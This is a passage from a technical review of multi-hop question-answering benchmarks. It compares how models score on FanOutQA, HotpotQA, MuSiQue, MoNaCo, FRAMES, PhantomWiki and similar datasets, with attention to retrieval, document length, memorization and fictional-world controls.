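GPT-4 grading can match equivalent answers such as "1 trillion" and "1000 billion", but it gives no partial credit. *ReaRAG* (2025), a later system for answering questions with search, uses a judging prompt with separate categories for responses that contain only part of the reference answer and responses that go beyond it. This suits fan-out questions better, because leaving a university out of a list and adding an extra one are different mistakes.

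### The results of 2024

The table gives loose accuracy in per cent.

| Solver | Context window (tokens) | Closed-book | Open-book | Evidence-provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 4,096 | 44.0 | 39.0 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4 | 8,096 | 35.5 | 31.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16,384 | 39.8 | 15.5 | 51.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,768 | 42.7 | | 54.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32,768 | 47.0 | 39.6 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 128,000 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
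| Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | 34.1 | 47.1 | 65.3 |
| People | | | 68.5 | |

The closed-book scores are high for questions that supposedly need seven articles, which suggests that the models had memorized many of the facts. The scores would have been higher if the models had attempted every question. GPT-4 declined to answer 44 per cent, usually because it lacked current data, while GPT-4-turbo declined only 5 per cent.

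Four of the six models that could use the search tool did worse with it than without it. (Mistral-7B got stuck in loops when it tried to search.) The researchers found that retrieved passages filled the context window until the original question dropped out, after which the model summarised the last passage instead of answering. When they tested this explanation by repeating the question after every search, Mixtral rose from 39.6 to 46.5 and LLaMA 2 from 39.0 to 43.1. This only brought them back to about their closed-book scores, and the gains were not statistically significant. The window still could not hold everything a question required, so GPT-4 now lost the earlier search results instead, searched for them again, and ran past a five-minute limit on 33.1 per cent of the questions.

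Accuracy also rose with context window size, with a moderate correlation in the open-book setting (r² = 0.558) and a strong one in the evidence-provided setting (r² = 0.782). This evidence is weak because it covers only six or seven models, and those with the largest windows were also among the most capable. A second experiment is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. When the researchers cut every window to 4,096 tokens, Claude 2.1's evidence-provided score fell from 65.3 to 49.0 and GPT-4-turbo's from 62.8 to 51.5. Mixtral, however, scored higher in the open-book setting with the smaller window (45.8) than with its full one.

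To measure human performance, the researchers asked 14 volunteers to answer ten questions each using Wikipedia, which took them 5 to 15 minutes per question. Their loose accuracy was 68.5 per cent and their strict accuracy 28.9, and GPT-4 marked 45.2 per cent of their answers correct. When the researchers marked the same answers by hand, with partial credit, the score was 84.7. Typing errors and different wordings thus lowered loose accuracy by about 16 points, and even a careful solver may be unable to get a strict score near 100.

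### How current models stand

Wizwand's *Multi-hop Reasoning on FanOutQA*, a web page that collects published results, lists F1 scores from October 2025 for GPT, Claude and Gemini models. All three scored between 69 and 72 with the best prompting method, while a GPT model scored about 49 with plain prompting. These scores can't be compared with the loose accuracies from 2024, but they show how much prompting alone can change a score. Wizwand's *Evidence Retrieval on FanOutQA* lists results from August 2025 for six search agents, which found between 35.6 and 61 per cent of the needed evidence, so coverage was evidently still a weakness.

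*AtlasNav* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores. It compares three ways for a language-model agent to explore a collection of documents. The agent either searches the raw files, builds a small workspace of relevant documents for each question, or uses a map of the collection made in advance, which is the paper's own method. The three methods scored close together on the 310 development questions.

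| Way of exploring | Loose accuracy | Strict accuracy | Turns taken in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw files | 79.65 | 39.35 | 6,596 |
| Workspace for each question | 81.42 | 44.19 | 6,493 |
| Map made in advance | 80.10 | 40.32 | 4,218 |

The best and worst strict scores differ by 15 questions, too few to rank the three methods with much confidence. All three score far above the best open-book results of 2024, which were 47.1 loose and 10.9 strict, and above the volunteers' 68.5 and 28.9. String matching lowered the volunteers' scores a lot, so this doesn't mean that the agent answers better than people do. The paper doesn't name the model behind these runs, but it gives their cost in yuan, as it does for its three Chinese models and not for GPT-5.6, which suggests that the runs used one of the Chinese models. Stronger models exist, so these scores aren't the best that models can do.

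On 400 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, the same three methods scored between 94.5 and 95.5 per cent. Guo and colleagues conclude that FanOutQA is difficult mainly because of aggregation, since the agent has to read, remember and combine many items before it answers. The gap between loose and strict accuracy is weak evidence for this. If an agent finds each string 81 per cent of the time and its misses are independent, it completes a list of four strings 43 per cent of the time and a list of five 35 per cent. These figures are close to the observed strict scores, so the gap could arise without any special difficulty in assembling the list.

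The agent's reading record shows that, with the workspace method, at least one needed article never came up on 6.5 per cent of questions, and the agent failed to open at least one on 28.7 per cent. So it often saw a needed article in its search results and didn't read it. The agent missed the strict mark on 55.8 per cent of questions, so on at least 27 per cent it had opened every needed article and still fell short. Those failures must come from reading, aggregation or the string matching itself, and a string score can't show which.

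The collection these agents searched was also much smaller than Wikipedia. It had 1,594 documents, about five for each of the 310 questions, so it may have contained little besides the evidence for them. Most of that evidence would not distract an agent working on a different question. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEEK*, compared all of the roughly 48,000 pairs of development questions and found that only 1.1 per cent share even one evidence page. Articles on grape varieties or manga are unlikely to mislead an agent looking for Cornell's Nobel laureates, just as a French commune did not mislead HotpotQA's solvers when they needed an animal.

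Gu and colleagues wanted a benchmark with many questions about the same documents, to test whether an agent's notes on one question help it with the next. They grouped FanOutQA's questions by topic and shared evidence and merged each group's articles into a collection of 0.9 to 2.1 million tokens. Each question still needed only a handful of the 38 to 87 articles in its group, and notes from one question were of little use for another, so they dropped the dataset for that purpose.

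A FanOutQA question shares evidence with only three or four of the other 309 on average, so a system that has worked through some of them gets little help with the rest. This small overlap is mostly an advantage for measuring how models combine facts. MuSiQue, by contrast, needed a careful split because it reuses single-hop questions.

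## What longer, more varied and more numerous documents change

A HotpotQA question has two opening paragraphs as evidence, while a FanOutQA question has an average of seven whole articles. Critics of the older datasets argue that short, similar passages and few documents per question make them too easy, or too narrow to show how a model would handle real research. You, Yu and Zhang (2026) object in *AgenticRAGTracer* that HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue come with short passages that a system can read all at once, whereas a search agent has to work in many steps.

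Five newer datasets require more reading. *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna et al., 2024) introduced FRAMES, whose questions draw on up to 15 Wikipedia articles. *MONACO* (Wolfson, Trivedi et al., 2025) contains questions that often need dozens of pages. Instead of Wikipedia, *NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu et al., 2025) uses novels, *DocHop-QA* (Park, Pyeon et al., 2025) uses biomedical papers, and *BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026) uses computer science papers.

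| Dataset | Documents needed per question | Length of each | Source | What the system reads or searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | About 90 words | Opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles | 10 paragraphs, or more than 5 million |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 2 or 4 | One summary | Wikipedia summaries | 10 paragraphs |
| MuSiQue | 2 to 4 | 20 to 300 words | Wikipedia paragraphs | 20 paragraphs |
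| FanOutQA | 7 on average | About 25,000 tokens | Whole Wikipedia articles | The needed articles, or live Wikipedia |
| FRAMES | 2 to 15 | Whole article | Wikipedia text and tables | The needed articles, or a copy of Wikipedia |
| MoNaCo | 43 on average, median 12 | Paragraph, table or list | Wikipedia | The needed evidence, or 80 million passages |
| NovelHopQA | 1 | 64,000 to 128,000 tokens | 83 novels | One long excerpt |
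| DocHop-QA | Mostly 2 | 10,000 to 15,000 tokens | Biomedical papers with tables and page images | The question's own papers |
| BRIDGE | 1 | Full paper | Computer science papers with tables and figures | The paper, or 3 pages from it |

The 90-word figure for HotpotQA is an estimate. *Knowledge Graph-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an average of 917 words per HotpotQA document, probably because it counts the ten supplied paragraphs as one document. Longer versions of the old datasets also exist. *LongRAG* (2024) reports that the text supplied with a HotpotQA question averages 9,151 words in LongBench, a collection of long-text tests.

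### Small collections to search

Many papers that report retrieval results on these datasets search a collection far smaller than Wikipedia. The practice began because 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue supplied paragraphs with each question but no collection to search. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) built a collection for each of the two by pooling the paragraphs of every question in the training, development and test sets. It kept the full-wiki collection for HotpotQA.

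Later work shrank the pools. To save cost, *HippoRAG* (2024), which presents a search system modelled on human long-term memory, took 1,000 questions from each dataset and pooled only their accompanying paragraphs. The pools had 11,656 passages for MuSiQue, 6,119 for 2WikiMultihopQA and 9,221 for HotpotQA, which no longer used its full collection. *MultiCube-RAG for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2026) and *SAG* (2026) use pools of the same sizes, except that HotpotQA's has 9,811. *Calibrated Fusion for Heterogeneous Graph-Vector Retrieval in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) has 11,654 passages for MuSiQue and 6,343 for 2WikiMultihopQA. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) builds smaller pools from 500 questions per dataset, and *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) uses 200 questions per dataset, which gives between 1,722 and 2,212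 passages.

HotpotQA's full-wiki setting has more than 500 times as many paragraphs as its usual pool of 9,811. The pool keeps some of the difficulty because it includes each question's eight distractors. But these resemble the question itself, so they compete with the right paragraph in the first search and probably not in the second. In the *Armada* example, the second search is for Ernest Cline. In all of Wikipedia, his article competes with those on other people called Cline, while in the pool it may be the only one with that name. A high score on a pool is therefore weak evidence that a system can use the result of one search in the next.

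MuSiQue's pool is harder in this respect because its distractors also include passages that could be mistaken for the correct ones at later hops. *Calibrated Fusion* describes the last hop's passage as the hardest to retrieve.

### What uniform pages give away

HotpotQA's passages follow the usual Wikipedia pattern, in which an article covers one entity, its title names the entity, and its first sentence says what kind of thing it is. A typical first sentence is "Guster is an American alternative rock band," and the article on Mother Love Bone opens in almost the same words.

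Because each Wikipedia page has one subject, finding the right page and identifying the right entity are nearly the same task. A solver seldom has to work out which of several people a sentence is about. Yang and colleagues told their question writers to use complete names, so a name copied from the question will often match a page title exactly, which helps with the search. The opening definition gives the entity's type in a fixed place, which makes shortcuts like the one in the bonobo question easy to take.

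The definitions also appear in the questions. The question about the towns that merged into Yodobashi ward describes the shop Yodobashi Camera, without naming it, as "the major Japanese retail chain specializing in electronics, PCs, cameras, and photographic equipment", which is almost word for word the first sentence of the shop's article. Solvers were supposed to identify the shop from its description, but a program can do so by counting shared words.

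Other kinds of text give readers fewer cues for identifying and connecting facts. A character in a novel may appear under a first name, a title or "she", in paragraphs that don't name their subject. A reader needs the column heading and caption to interpret a number in a scientific table. Wikipedia itself is less uniform than it appears in these datasets, because much of its information is in tables. In MoNaCo, 67.8 per cent of the evidence is in tables and 29.5 per cent is in sentences.

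It is hard to say how many points the uniformity adds, because none of the studies in this section rewrote the passages in another style while keeping the questions the same. Uniformity alone can't make a dataset easy, though, since datasets built from the same encyclopedia differ widely in difficulty. *SimpleWikiSearch* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with an offline copy of Wikipedia to search. By the more lenient of two measures, the model scored 86.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 70.9 on HotpotQA and 35.4 on MuSiQue. Some of MuSiQue's low score probably comes from questions with a second valid answer, which are more common there, but they can hardly account for the 50-point gap between MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA.

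You and colleagues found a similar pattern on their own dataset. Its 1,305 questions also come from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote them by joining simple questions into chains and comparisons. The researchers rejected any question that a model could answer without documents or with one document missing, and people then checked the rest. With a search tool, GPT-5 matched the reference exactly on 48.4 per cent of two-hop chain questions but on only 22.6 per cent of four-hop ones. That is 19 of just 84 four-hop questions, and a more lenient language-model grader marked 39.3 per cent of them correct. The dataset is still much harder than HotpotQA, and unfamiliar kinds of documents can't explain the difficulty.

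### More documents in the same amount of text

Adding documents to a question usually also adds text, so either change could lower the score. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *More Documents, Same Length*, using the 2,417 development questions of MuSiQue. They cut the number of paragraphs from 20 to 15, 10, 8 and then only the two to four gold ones. Each time, they extended the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia articles to keep the total length the same. They also kept the gold information at about the same positions in the text.

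With the total length held constant, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 did better with fewer documents, by 5 to 10 per cent on average, though the effect was weaker for the smaller models. Qwen2, the third family of open models tested, scored about the same regardless of the number of documents.

A further test suggests that the kind of document matters more than the number. When the researchers replaced MuSiQue's distractors with random Wikipedia paragraphs, the large models improved as the number of documents rose. Random paragraphs are easier to ignore than a paragraph about, say, another president. The main experiment also changed the content slightly, because removing a distractor removed a competing entity and replaced it with more text about the remaining ones. Its result could therefore reflect fewer competing entities rather than fewer documents.

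Length and distraction together lower scores far more. With only the gold paragraphs, Qwen2 72B scored 0.61 F1 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.44, and Levy and colleagues describe these scores as significantly higher than those in any padded version. The models are now old, but the design would work just as well with new ones.

### Longer text around the same evidence

Gupta and colleagues varied the length of the text and the number of hops separately. They took 83 out-of-copyright novels and, for each, had a language model suggest "anchor" words central to the plot, such as a character's name. A one-hop question comes from one paragraph containing an anchor. For each further hop, a program adds a paragraph that contains the anchor and another word from the text so far, and GPT-4o rewrites the question so that it uses all the paragraphs. They produced 1,000 questions for each number of hops from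 one to four.

Seven models answered the questions from the gold paragraphs alone. The researchers dropped every question that any model missed, then tested the models on the rest, using continuous excerpts of 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. The table gives the models' average accuracy in per cent.

| Hops | Gold paragraphs only, before filtering | 64,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
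|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2 | 86.4 | 83.5 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 93.8 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 73.5 |
| 3 | 93.5 | 77.1 | 74.7 | 72.0 |
| 4 | 93.2 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 68.9 |

Given only the gold paragraphs, the models scored about one point lower on four-hop questions than on one-hop questions, but with the long excerpts the gap was 11 to 13 points. Doubling the excerpt from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered scores by about five points, and by nearly the same amount for one-hop and four-hop questions, so the effects of excerpt length and hop count are roughly additive.

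The models probably could combine four paragraphs once they had them but struggled to find all four, because each extra hop in a long text is one more paragraph to locate. The strongest models had the same difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.3 per cent on one-hop questions in the shortest excerpts but 78.6 per cent on four-hop questions in the longest.

The hops in NovelHopQA also test combination only mildly. All the paragraphs for a question mention the same anchor, so a solver can search for the anchor's name without first solving one hop to find the next. The filter exaggerates how much length lowers scores. It kept only questions that all seven models had just answered correctly, some presumably by luck, so scores would have dropped a little on a second attempt even without the extra text.

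### Many pages for one question

FRAMES has 824 questions that people wrote using multiple Wikipedia articles. About 36 per cent need two articles, 35 per cent three and 16 per cent four. Most therefore need no more documents than MuSiQue's questions, but the documents are complete articles and the questions often end in a calculation. One asks how many years earlier Punxsutawney Phil, a weather-predicting groundhog from Pennsylvania, would have to have lived to make a prediction in the same state as the US capital. The solver has to find the date of the first prediction and the year the capital left Pennsylvania, then subtract.

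Krishna and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model of 2024, which answered 40.8 per cent of the questions correctly from memory. Giving it the four articles that best matched each question's words raised this only to 47.4 per cent, because the search found just 15 per cent of the needed articles. The model reached 66 per cent when it could search in several steps, and 72.9 per cent when it was given all the needed articles. Searching in several steps therefore achieved about four fifths of the gain from having every needed article.

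Even with every article supplied, the model failed on 27 per cent of the questions. About 80 per cent of those questions involved numbers, tables or some final operation, such as writing a year in Roman numerals. HotpotQA and MuSiQue rarely test these skills, so a model could do very well on them and still have the same weakness. But a weakness in arithmetic and reading tables is little evidence of whether the model can use the result of one hop in the next.

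MoNaCo's questions require many more documents. Wolfson and colleagues asked crowd workers to write questions that would interest a particular person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef. One question is whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have women as leaders, and answering it takes 719 Wikipedia pages. Experienced workers split each question into steps, a program turned the steps into simple questions, and other workers answered about 90,000 of these. The 1,315 original questions need 43.3 pages on average, but the median is only 12 because a few questions need far more pages than the rest.

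MoNaCo's questions take five steps on average but break down into 66.5 simple questions, because one step may have to be repeated for every political party in Europe. MoNaCo is therefore closer to FanOutQA than to MuSiQue, but its questions involve more comparing and counting at the end. By the researchers' count, 38 per cent of a sample of its questions require an operation such as finding a maximum or an average, compared with 6 per cent for FanOutQA and 2.5 per cent for both HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

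OpenAI's o3 had the highest score of the 15 models tested on MoNaCo, 61.2 per cent F1, and got 38.7 per cent of the questions completely right. GPT-5 scored 60.1. The models had no documents and answered from memory, so these scores don't measure how well they read many documents. On such questions a model has to recall hundreds of facts without missing any. Part of the difficulty was making complete lists. When Wolfson and colleagues asked GPT-4o only the list questions, 75 to 80 per cent of the items it gave were right, but the share of the right items that it found fell sharply as the lists got longer. Half of MoNaCo's answers also change over time, some every year, so a model may lose points for being more up to date than the reference answer.

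The researchers gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B all the evidence in the prompt. Both models gained about ten points, but neither got past 59 per cent F1. This result is more relevant to combining facts, since failures of search or memory can't explain the remaining errors. It doesn't show which part of the remaining work went wrong, because the models had to read a very long prompt, understand tables, keep track of dozens of intermediate answers and do the sum at the end.

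When the researchers used ordinary search to retrieve 20 passages per question from a collection of 80 million, the models scored more than 12 points lower than they had from memory. The average question needs evidence from more than 40 pages, so a single search of this kind couldn't have supplied it all. More surprisingly, the models did not ignore the poor results, although they had been instructed to.

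### Tables, figures and scientific papers

Scientific papers are longer and more technical than Wikipedia articles, and some of their evidence is in tables and figures. DocHop-QA has 11,379 questions over papers from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research. Language models wrote most of the questions from 11 patterns, such as what the main challenges in a field are and how a given method could address them. Each correct answer is a set of passages from the papers, and the score measures how many words a model's answer shares with those passages.

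Park and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 50 questions, varying its access to the evidence. They scored it with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

| What the solver had | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| The question only | 10.2 |
| Five passages found by search | 28.2 |
| The gold passages | 48.5 |
| People with the full papers | 58.6 |

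The model scored 20 points lower with search than with gold passages, twice the gap between its score with gold passages and the human score. So finding the evidence was the larger problem for this model too. The first five search results included 76 per cent of the relevant passages, but the search found all the evidence for only 39 per cent of the questions.

Adding page images to the text helped less, raising the model's score on BLEU, a related word-overlap measure, from 26.0 to 29.7. Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model, scored only 31.8, so BLEU probably doesn't distinguish poor answers from good ones worded differently than the reference. A language model that checked the whole dataset also rated about a quarter of the reference answers low for completeness.

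The papers also differ less from Wikipedia than their length suggests. Three quarters of the questions are of a type whose evidence comes mostly from abstracts. An abstract, like the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, is a short, self-contained summary of the main points.

Each of BRIDGE's 11,857 questions is about a single paper, and the evidence is usually spread over several pages. Xiang and colleagues used a language model to score the answers from 0 to 5. ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.63 when the main evidence was in text, 4.54 when it was in a figure and 4.10 when it was in a table. Gemini 3 dropped further on tables, from 4.25 to 3.37. These scores and the errors on FRAMES are fair evidence that tables are harder than prose for these models, and the old Wikipedia datasets have no tables.

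Scores also fell when the evidence was deeper in the paper. ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.69 when all the evidence was on the first two pages and 3.88 when the last piece was on pages 11 to 20. But results tables tend to come late in a paper, so position and type of evidence probably vary together, and the averages can't separate their effects. Unlike in NovelHopQA, the number of hops made no visible difference, with scores of 4.43 for two hops and 4.42 for three or more. This may be because two hops in a paper often lead to the same section.

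As with MoNaCo, adding a search step lowered performance. Gemini 3 scored 3.99 when it received the full paper, but about 2.3 when it received only three pages chosen by ColPali, a program that searches page images. A full paper fits easily into a current model's context window, and leaving out pages can remove information needed for one of the question's hops.

### Why short passages remain useful

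Defenders of short passages can reply that such passages isolate reasoning from retrieval. A model that fails on 20 short paragraphs can't have overlooked a sentence deep in a long document or searched for the wrong thing, so the error is likely to be in understanding the question or combining the facts. Park and colleagues make the same choice with long documents, saying they designed DocHop-QA to isolate the integration of evidence from the full search process.

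The results above mostly support this reply. In NovelHopQA, DocHop-QA and FRAMES, models scored much higher when given the right text. A low score on long or numerous documents therefore often reflects missing evidence, and it shows little about whether a model can combine facts unless the model is also tested on the same questions with only the evidence. MoNaCo is the main exception, because its questions remained hard even when models were given all the evidence.

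But the reply only works if short passages can still distinguish between models. Current models already answer nearly all of MuSiQue's sound questions correctly, while longer documents still show differences between models. On MoNaCo, o3 and GPT-5 scored about the same as weaker models on questions that need few pages, but much higher on those that need more than 20.

FanOutQA's 2024 scores are already out of date, and the scores on the newer datasets are also becoming outdated. The FRAMES results come from a 2024 model, the MoNaCo and NovelHopQA results come from models from 2025 or earlier, and several generations of stronger models have appeared since. These results probably understate what a leading model could do today, and they are best read as evidence of what makes such questions hard.

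## Closed-book tests and fictional worlds

A model given short passages won't get an answer wrong because of a failed search, but it may still get one right from memory. Developers train language models on Wikipedia, so a model may already know what the passages say. A correct answer gets the same score whether the model read and combined the passages or ignored them.

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives the example of the question "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?" A language model given no passages answered "Mike Medavoy", the reference answer. The intended hops lead from the film to Orion Pictures, then to Medavoy, one of Orion's founders.

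### Three ways to be right without a passage

The model may have recalled that Orion distributed *UHF* and that Medavoy co-founded Orion, then combined the two facts. This would be compositional reasoning that uses memory instead of the passages.

A model that answers a closed-book question correctly may have seen the question and its answer during training, which researchers call contamination. The answers to the development sets of HotpotQA and MuSiQue are public, so copies of them can end up in the web pages that developers collect for training. A model that has memorized a question and its answer can respond correctly without knowing the facts the question is meant to combine.

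The model may also have guessed from the type of answer. If asked who founded a film company, it could name a well-known film executive and occasionally be right. Guessing works best on comparison questions, most of which offer two options. These make up 20 per cent of HotpotQA's development set, so blind guessing on them would add about 10 points to the overall score.

The usual checks for contamination look for text that appears in both a benchmark and the training data. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of search agents, points out that these checks miss a model that has never seen the benchmark but has learned all the facts needed to answer its questions.

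Dates can help separate contamination from knowledge of the facts. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen models questions about films, without any documents. Other researchers had compiled the questions in March 2024. Qwen2-72B, whose training data ends in June 2023, answered 24.4 per cent correctly. Qwen2.5-72B, with data up to October 2023, answered 34.3 per cent, and the smaller Qwen3-32B, with data up to mid-2024, answered 43.9 per cent. The data for Qwen2.5 ends before the question set existed, so its ten-point gain can't be contamination and most likely reflects knowing more of the facts. Qwen3 could have gained from both.

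### What models answer from memory

The table gives closed-book results from two 2026 papers, each using 1,000 questions per dataset. Scores are exact match, with F1 in brackets.

| Model | Tested by | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | *Hi-Q* (2026) | 29.4 (39.7) | 23.1 (28.8) | 13.1 (21.7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026), in *GRASP* | 39.5 (53.2) | 39.6 (49.0) | 17.8 (29.1) |
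| GPT-5 | *Hi-Q* | | | 25.0 (37.6) |

None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, which can probably answer more from memory. MuSiQue's scores are the lowest, partly because it has no comparison questions, which are easier to guess, and partly because of its memory filter. Even so, GPT-5 answers a quarter of its questions exactly right. FanOutQA also had high closed-book scores in 2024.

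Closed-book scores depend heavily on the prompt. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model without retrieved text answered 67 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly when told to give its best guess, and none when it wasn't. The full system, with retrieval, reached 86 per cent. A low closed-book score may therefore mean that the model declined to answer, and scores from papers with different prompts are hard to compare.

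Subtracting a model's closed-book score from its score with passages gives only the minimum share of questions it relied on the passages to answer correctly. With a single search, Gemini 3 Flash matched 57.2 per cent of the HotpotQA reference answers, compared with 39.5 per cent from memory. It therefore got at least 17.7 per cent of the questions right only with the search results. For its other correct answers, it may have relied on the passages, on memory or on both.

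On 2WikiMultihopQA, the same search lowered the score from 39.6 to 36.1. One search often returns only part of the evidence, and a model that relies only on the retrieved text can then do worse than one that uses what it learned in training.

Memory also affects tests in which the system has to search for everything. *Hi-Q* reports that GPT-5, when rewriting sub-questions as search queries, often filled in bridge entities that no search had returned. In HotpotQA's *Armada* example, a model that knows who wrote the novel can search for Ernest Cline straight away. The full-wiki setting is a strict test of carrying a result from one hop to the next only if the model doesn't already know that result.

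### Removing the questions a model knows

One remedy is to discard questions that models can answer without the documents. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for agents, the researchers put all 1,604 candidate questions to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the documents, and flagged for removal any that at least two models answered correctly. They told the models to abstain when unsure, so some questions the models could have guessed probably remained.

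This kind of filter is reliable only for the models used to do the filtering. Han and colleagues filtered their 338 MuSiQue questions with a single reference model, which answered 14 without the passages. They caution that the remaining questions may not be hard for the other models they tested. MuSiQue's own filter has become less reliable as newer models have appeared, and the same will happen to any new filter.

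Jenkins and colleagues keep every question but weight it by how rarely the model gets it right unaided. They ask the model each question ten times and set the weight to −log₂ r, where r is the fraction of correct answers. A question the model gets right every time has weight 0, one it gets right half the time has weight 1, and one it gets right once in ten tries has weight 3.3. They apply these weights when comparing how many tokens different systems use per correct answer, but the same weighting would work for accuracy.

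### Rewriting Wikipedia passages

Another remedy is to change the facts so that a model can't answer correctly from memory. For *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) started with 300 Wikipedia passages. A language model replaced names, noun phrases and other key words, and the researchers then translated the result into Chinese and back to change the wording. People checked the grammar and searched the internet to make sure the new facts didn't match real ones. For each passage, a model wrote one two-hop, one three-hop and one four-hop question, for 900 in total.

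GPT-4 scored 69.9 by exact match on a sample of HotpotQA questions and 53.1 on CofCA's two-hop questions. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 72.2 and 59.4. These gaps don't measure memory alone, because the two sets have different questions, written in different ways.

In a second, more informative experiment, Wu and colleagues tested the models on 300 more HotpotQA passages at each stage of the rewriting. The table gives exact-match scores for four of the six models.

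| Model | Original passages | Names and key words replaced | Also paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78.4 | 71.6 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4 | 71.4 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.6 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.3 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

Replacing the key words lowered all six models' scores by 4 to 8 points. Paraphrasing the passages by translating them into Chinese and back lowered scores by another 2 to 3 points, although it changed no facts. Some of that second drop may come from losing Wikipedia's familiar wording, but the translation can also make a passage clumsier. Paraphrasing accounted for between a fifth and two fifths of the total drop, so the gap between scores on real and rewritten text overstates how much models depend on remembered facts.

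Altering facts one at a time can also make articles contradict each other. Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) note in *PhantomWiki* that moving Mozart's birth to 2025 would also require changing Beethoven's article, which mentions that the two may have met in 1787. The more articles a question draws on, the more of these contradictions someone has to find.

### Generated worlds

Gong and colleagues avoid contradictions by inventing all the people and facts. Their program generates family trees and friendships for a chosen number of people, gives each person a birth date, a job and a hobby, and uses templates to write a short article about each, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." The program then builds questions from a grammar, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?", and a logic program finds every correct answer.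 Researchers can generate a new world for each test, so models have no fixed set of answers to memorize.

The table gives F1 for two models. They either had all the articles in the prompt, with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, or looked up articles with a search tool.

| People in the world | GPT-4o, all articles | Llama 3.3 70B, all articles | GPT-4o, searching | Llama 3.3 70B, searching |
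|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 48.4 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| 500 | 41.0 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 35.6 |
| 5,000 | too long | too long | 36.9 | 30.9 |

Even the smallest world, whose articles total about 16,000 tokens, was hard for the models of early 2025, mostly because of the number of steps in the questions. The models answered the easiest questions almost perfectly, but some questions chain eight relations, and "nephew" alone takes two steps, from a person to a sibling and then to the sibling's son. Models that searched only once before answering scored near zero on questions of five or more steps, for the same reason that one search misses Ernest Cline.

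PhantomWiki has no version with real people, so these scores can't show how much memory raises scores on other benchmarks. They are evidence of how well models follow long chains of reasoning in plain text when they can't recall the answers.

### One world under two sets of names

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, built the missing comparison. They sampled connected facts from Wikidata and renamed the people, places and organisations consistently. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. A language model wrote documents about the invented world, and a further step put the real names back to make a second copy. The two collections have 6,290 documents each, with the same sentences and different names, and 1,200 matching questions of two to four hops. The researchers call the difference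 in score between them the knowledge advantage:

KA = score with real names − score with invented names

In closed-book tests, six models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Kimi K2, scored about 20 F1 with real names and almost 0 with invented ones.

These two scores help separate the three ways a model can answer correctly without a passage. The questions were newly written, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training, and the score of almost 0 shows that guessing from the type of answer helped little. Most of the 20 points must therefore have come from knowing the facts. MuSiQue's closed-book scores of 22 to 38 F1 are similar or somewhat higher, so contamination may explain part of them but isn't needed to explain most.

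One search before answering raised the scores in both worlds but widened the gap between them, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively. When the models received ten documents that included all the gold ones, the gap disappeared, and in some cases they did better with the invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts can distract a model from the text.

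This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that models can combine facts they have never seen before. Their knowledge of real names mainly helped them find the evidence, and the search was less successful in the invented world. This may be partly because the search system used GPT-5-mini to index the documents, and the index was poorer for unfamiliar names.

The gap only partly closed in a second task, where an agent had to get from one page to another by following links. With only the links visible, GPT-5-mini's success rate was about 30 points higher in the real world than in the fictional one. Letting it read the pages narrowed the gap by 9.3 points. Prior knowledge helps an agent choose links even when it can read the pages. An agent heading for Brussels, for example, will try the link to Ghent if it knows that both cities are in Belgium.

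Yun and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues in REALHOP, also replace real entities, but combine this with other changes to the evidence.

### Training in fictional worlds

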